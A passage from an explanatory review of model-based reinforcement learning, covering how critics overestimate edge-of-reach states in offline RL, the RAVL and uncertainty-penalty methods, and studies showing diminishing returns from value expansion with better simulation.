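3. The critic learns the value of a state from what happens next. A rollout can reach an edge-of-reach state only on its last step, after which nothing is simulated, so the critic never learns that state's value.
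4. The critic still uses its guess for that state to update the value of the state before it. If the guess is too high, the error spreads backwards.
5. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, so it moves toward the states that the critic overestimates most.

The size of the errors supports this explanation. On the benchmark, the critic's values grew beyond 10 billion when the agent trained in a learned model without a penalty. With γ = 0.99, such a value would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The simulated rewards were below 10 and no higher than the real ones, so errors in the predicted rewards could not have caused this growth. In a simple test environment, the researchers gave the critic the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone. This solved the problem completely, although these states made up 0.4% of the states in training.

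Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Models tend to be less certain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to be. A penalty for uncertainty therefore keeps the agent away from many states the critic has not learned about. In their tests, MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately (0.27 to 0.49) with disagreement among several critics. RAVL addresses the critic directly by training an ensemble of critics and using their lowest estimate.

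A penalty that improves an agent's benchmark score may therefore not be detecting model errors at all. An agent can also fail after its designers improve the world model, because the penalty shrinks while the critic remains just as unreliable. Carried confidence offers little protection, since a plan with a critic value of 10 billion and a carried confidence of 1% still scores 100 million. A designer has to measure uncertainty about the critic separately from uncertainty about the transitions.

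The experiment doesn't show that model errors are harmless. The benchmark's learned models were accurate over short rollouts, so the critic's errors could easily outweigh the models' errors. Sims and colleagues call model error a separate problem, and on tasks with camera images they got better results when they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside their multiple critics. Someone with a perfect model would also have no reason to keep the rollouts short. MOReL's rollouts can last up to 500 steps, so model exploitation is a more likely cause than truncation for the drop in performance that Kidambi and colleagues saw when they removed its halting rule.

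### Small gains from better simulation

Another objection is that an agent might gain very little even from knowing perfectly which steps to trust. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) tested how much a critic benefits from more accurate simulation in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On five control tasks, they computed the critic's training targets from rollouts of up to 30 steps, using either a learned model or the environment's own simulator. Lengthening the rollouts improved performance for the first few steps, but in most cases going beyond five hardly helped, even with the perfect model.

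A longer version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), reports that a perfect model improved final performance by at most about 20%. With a learned model, the results were close to those of Retrace, a method that computes similar targets from recorded real trajectories. Retrace ran up to 15 times faster than the model-based method did with five-step rollouts. On four small video games, the perfect model did not help.

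When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that the average target was almost the same for every rollout length. This suggests that the critic's estimates were already about right on average, which left the simulation little to correct. Longer rollouts also make the targets more variable, but the pattern was the same when the researchers removed this variation or averaged it out. Changing the discount factor made no difference on the one task where they tried it.

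In STEVE and the training half of LucidWM, the confidence weight only adjusts the critic's training targets. These results suggest that, on tasks like these, such a weight can make up for a poor model but is unlikely to do much better than a perfect model without weights. The agents in this study kept collecting real data, so they could discover and correct overestimated values. An offline agent can't do this, which may explain why Ni and colleagues needed hundreds of simulated steps when five were enough here.

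The study does not cover planners that choose among simulated plans. A critic's estimates of what the current policy will earn can be accurate on average but inaccurate for an unusual sequence of actions. A planner has to compare many such sequences, so a single large error can determine which one it picks. In the two-room task that Tian and colleagues studied, the world model often rated a failing plan above an earlier one that worked, which a perfect model would not have done.
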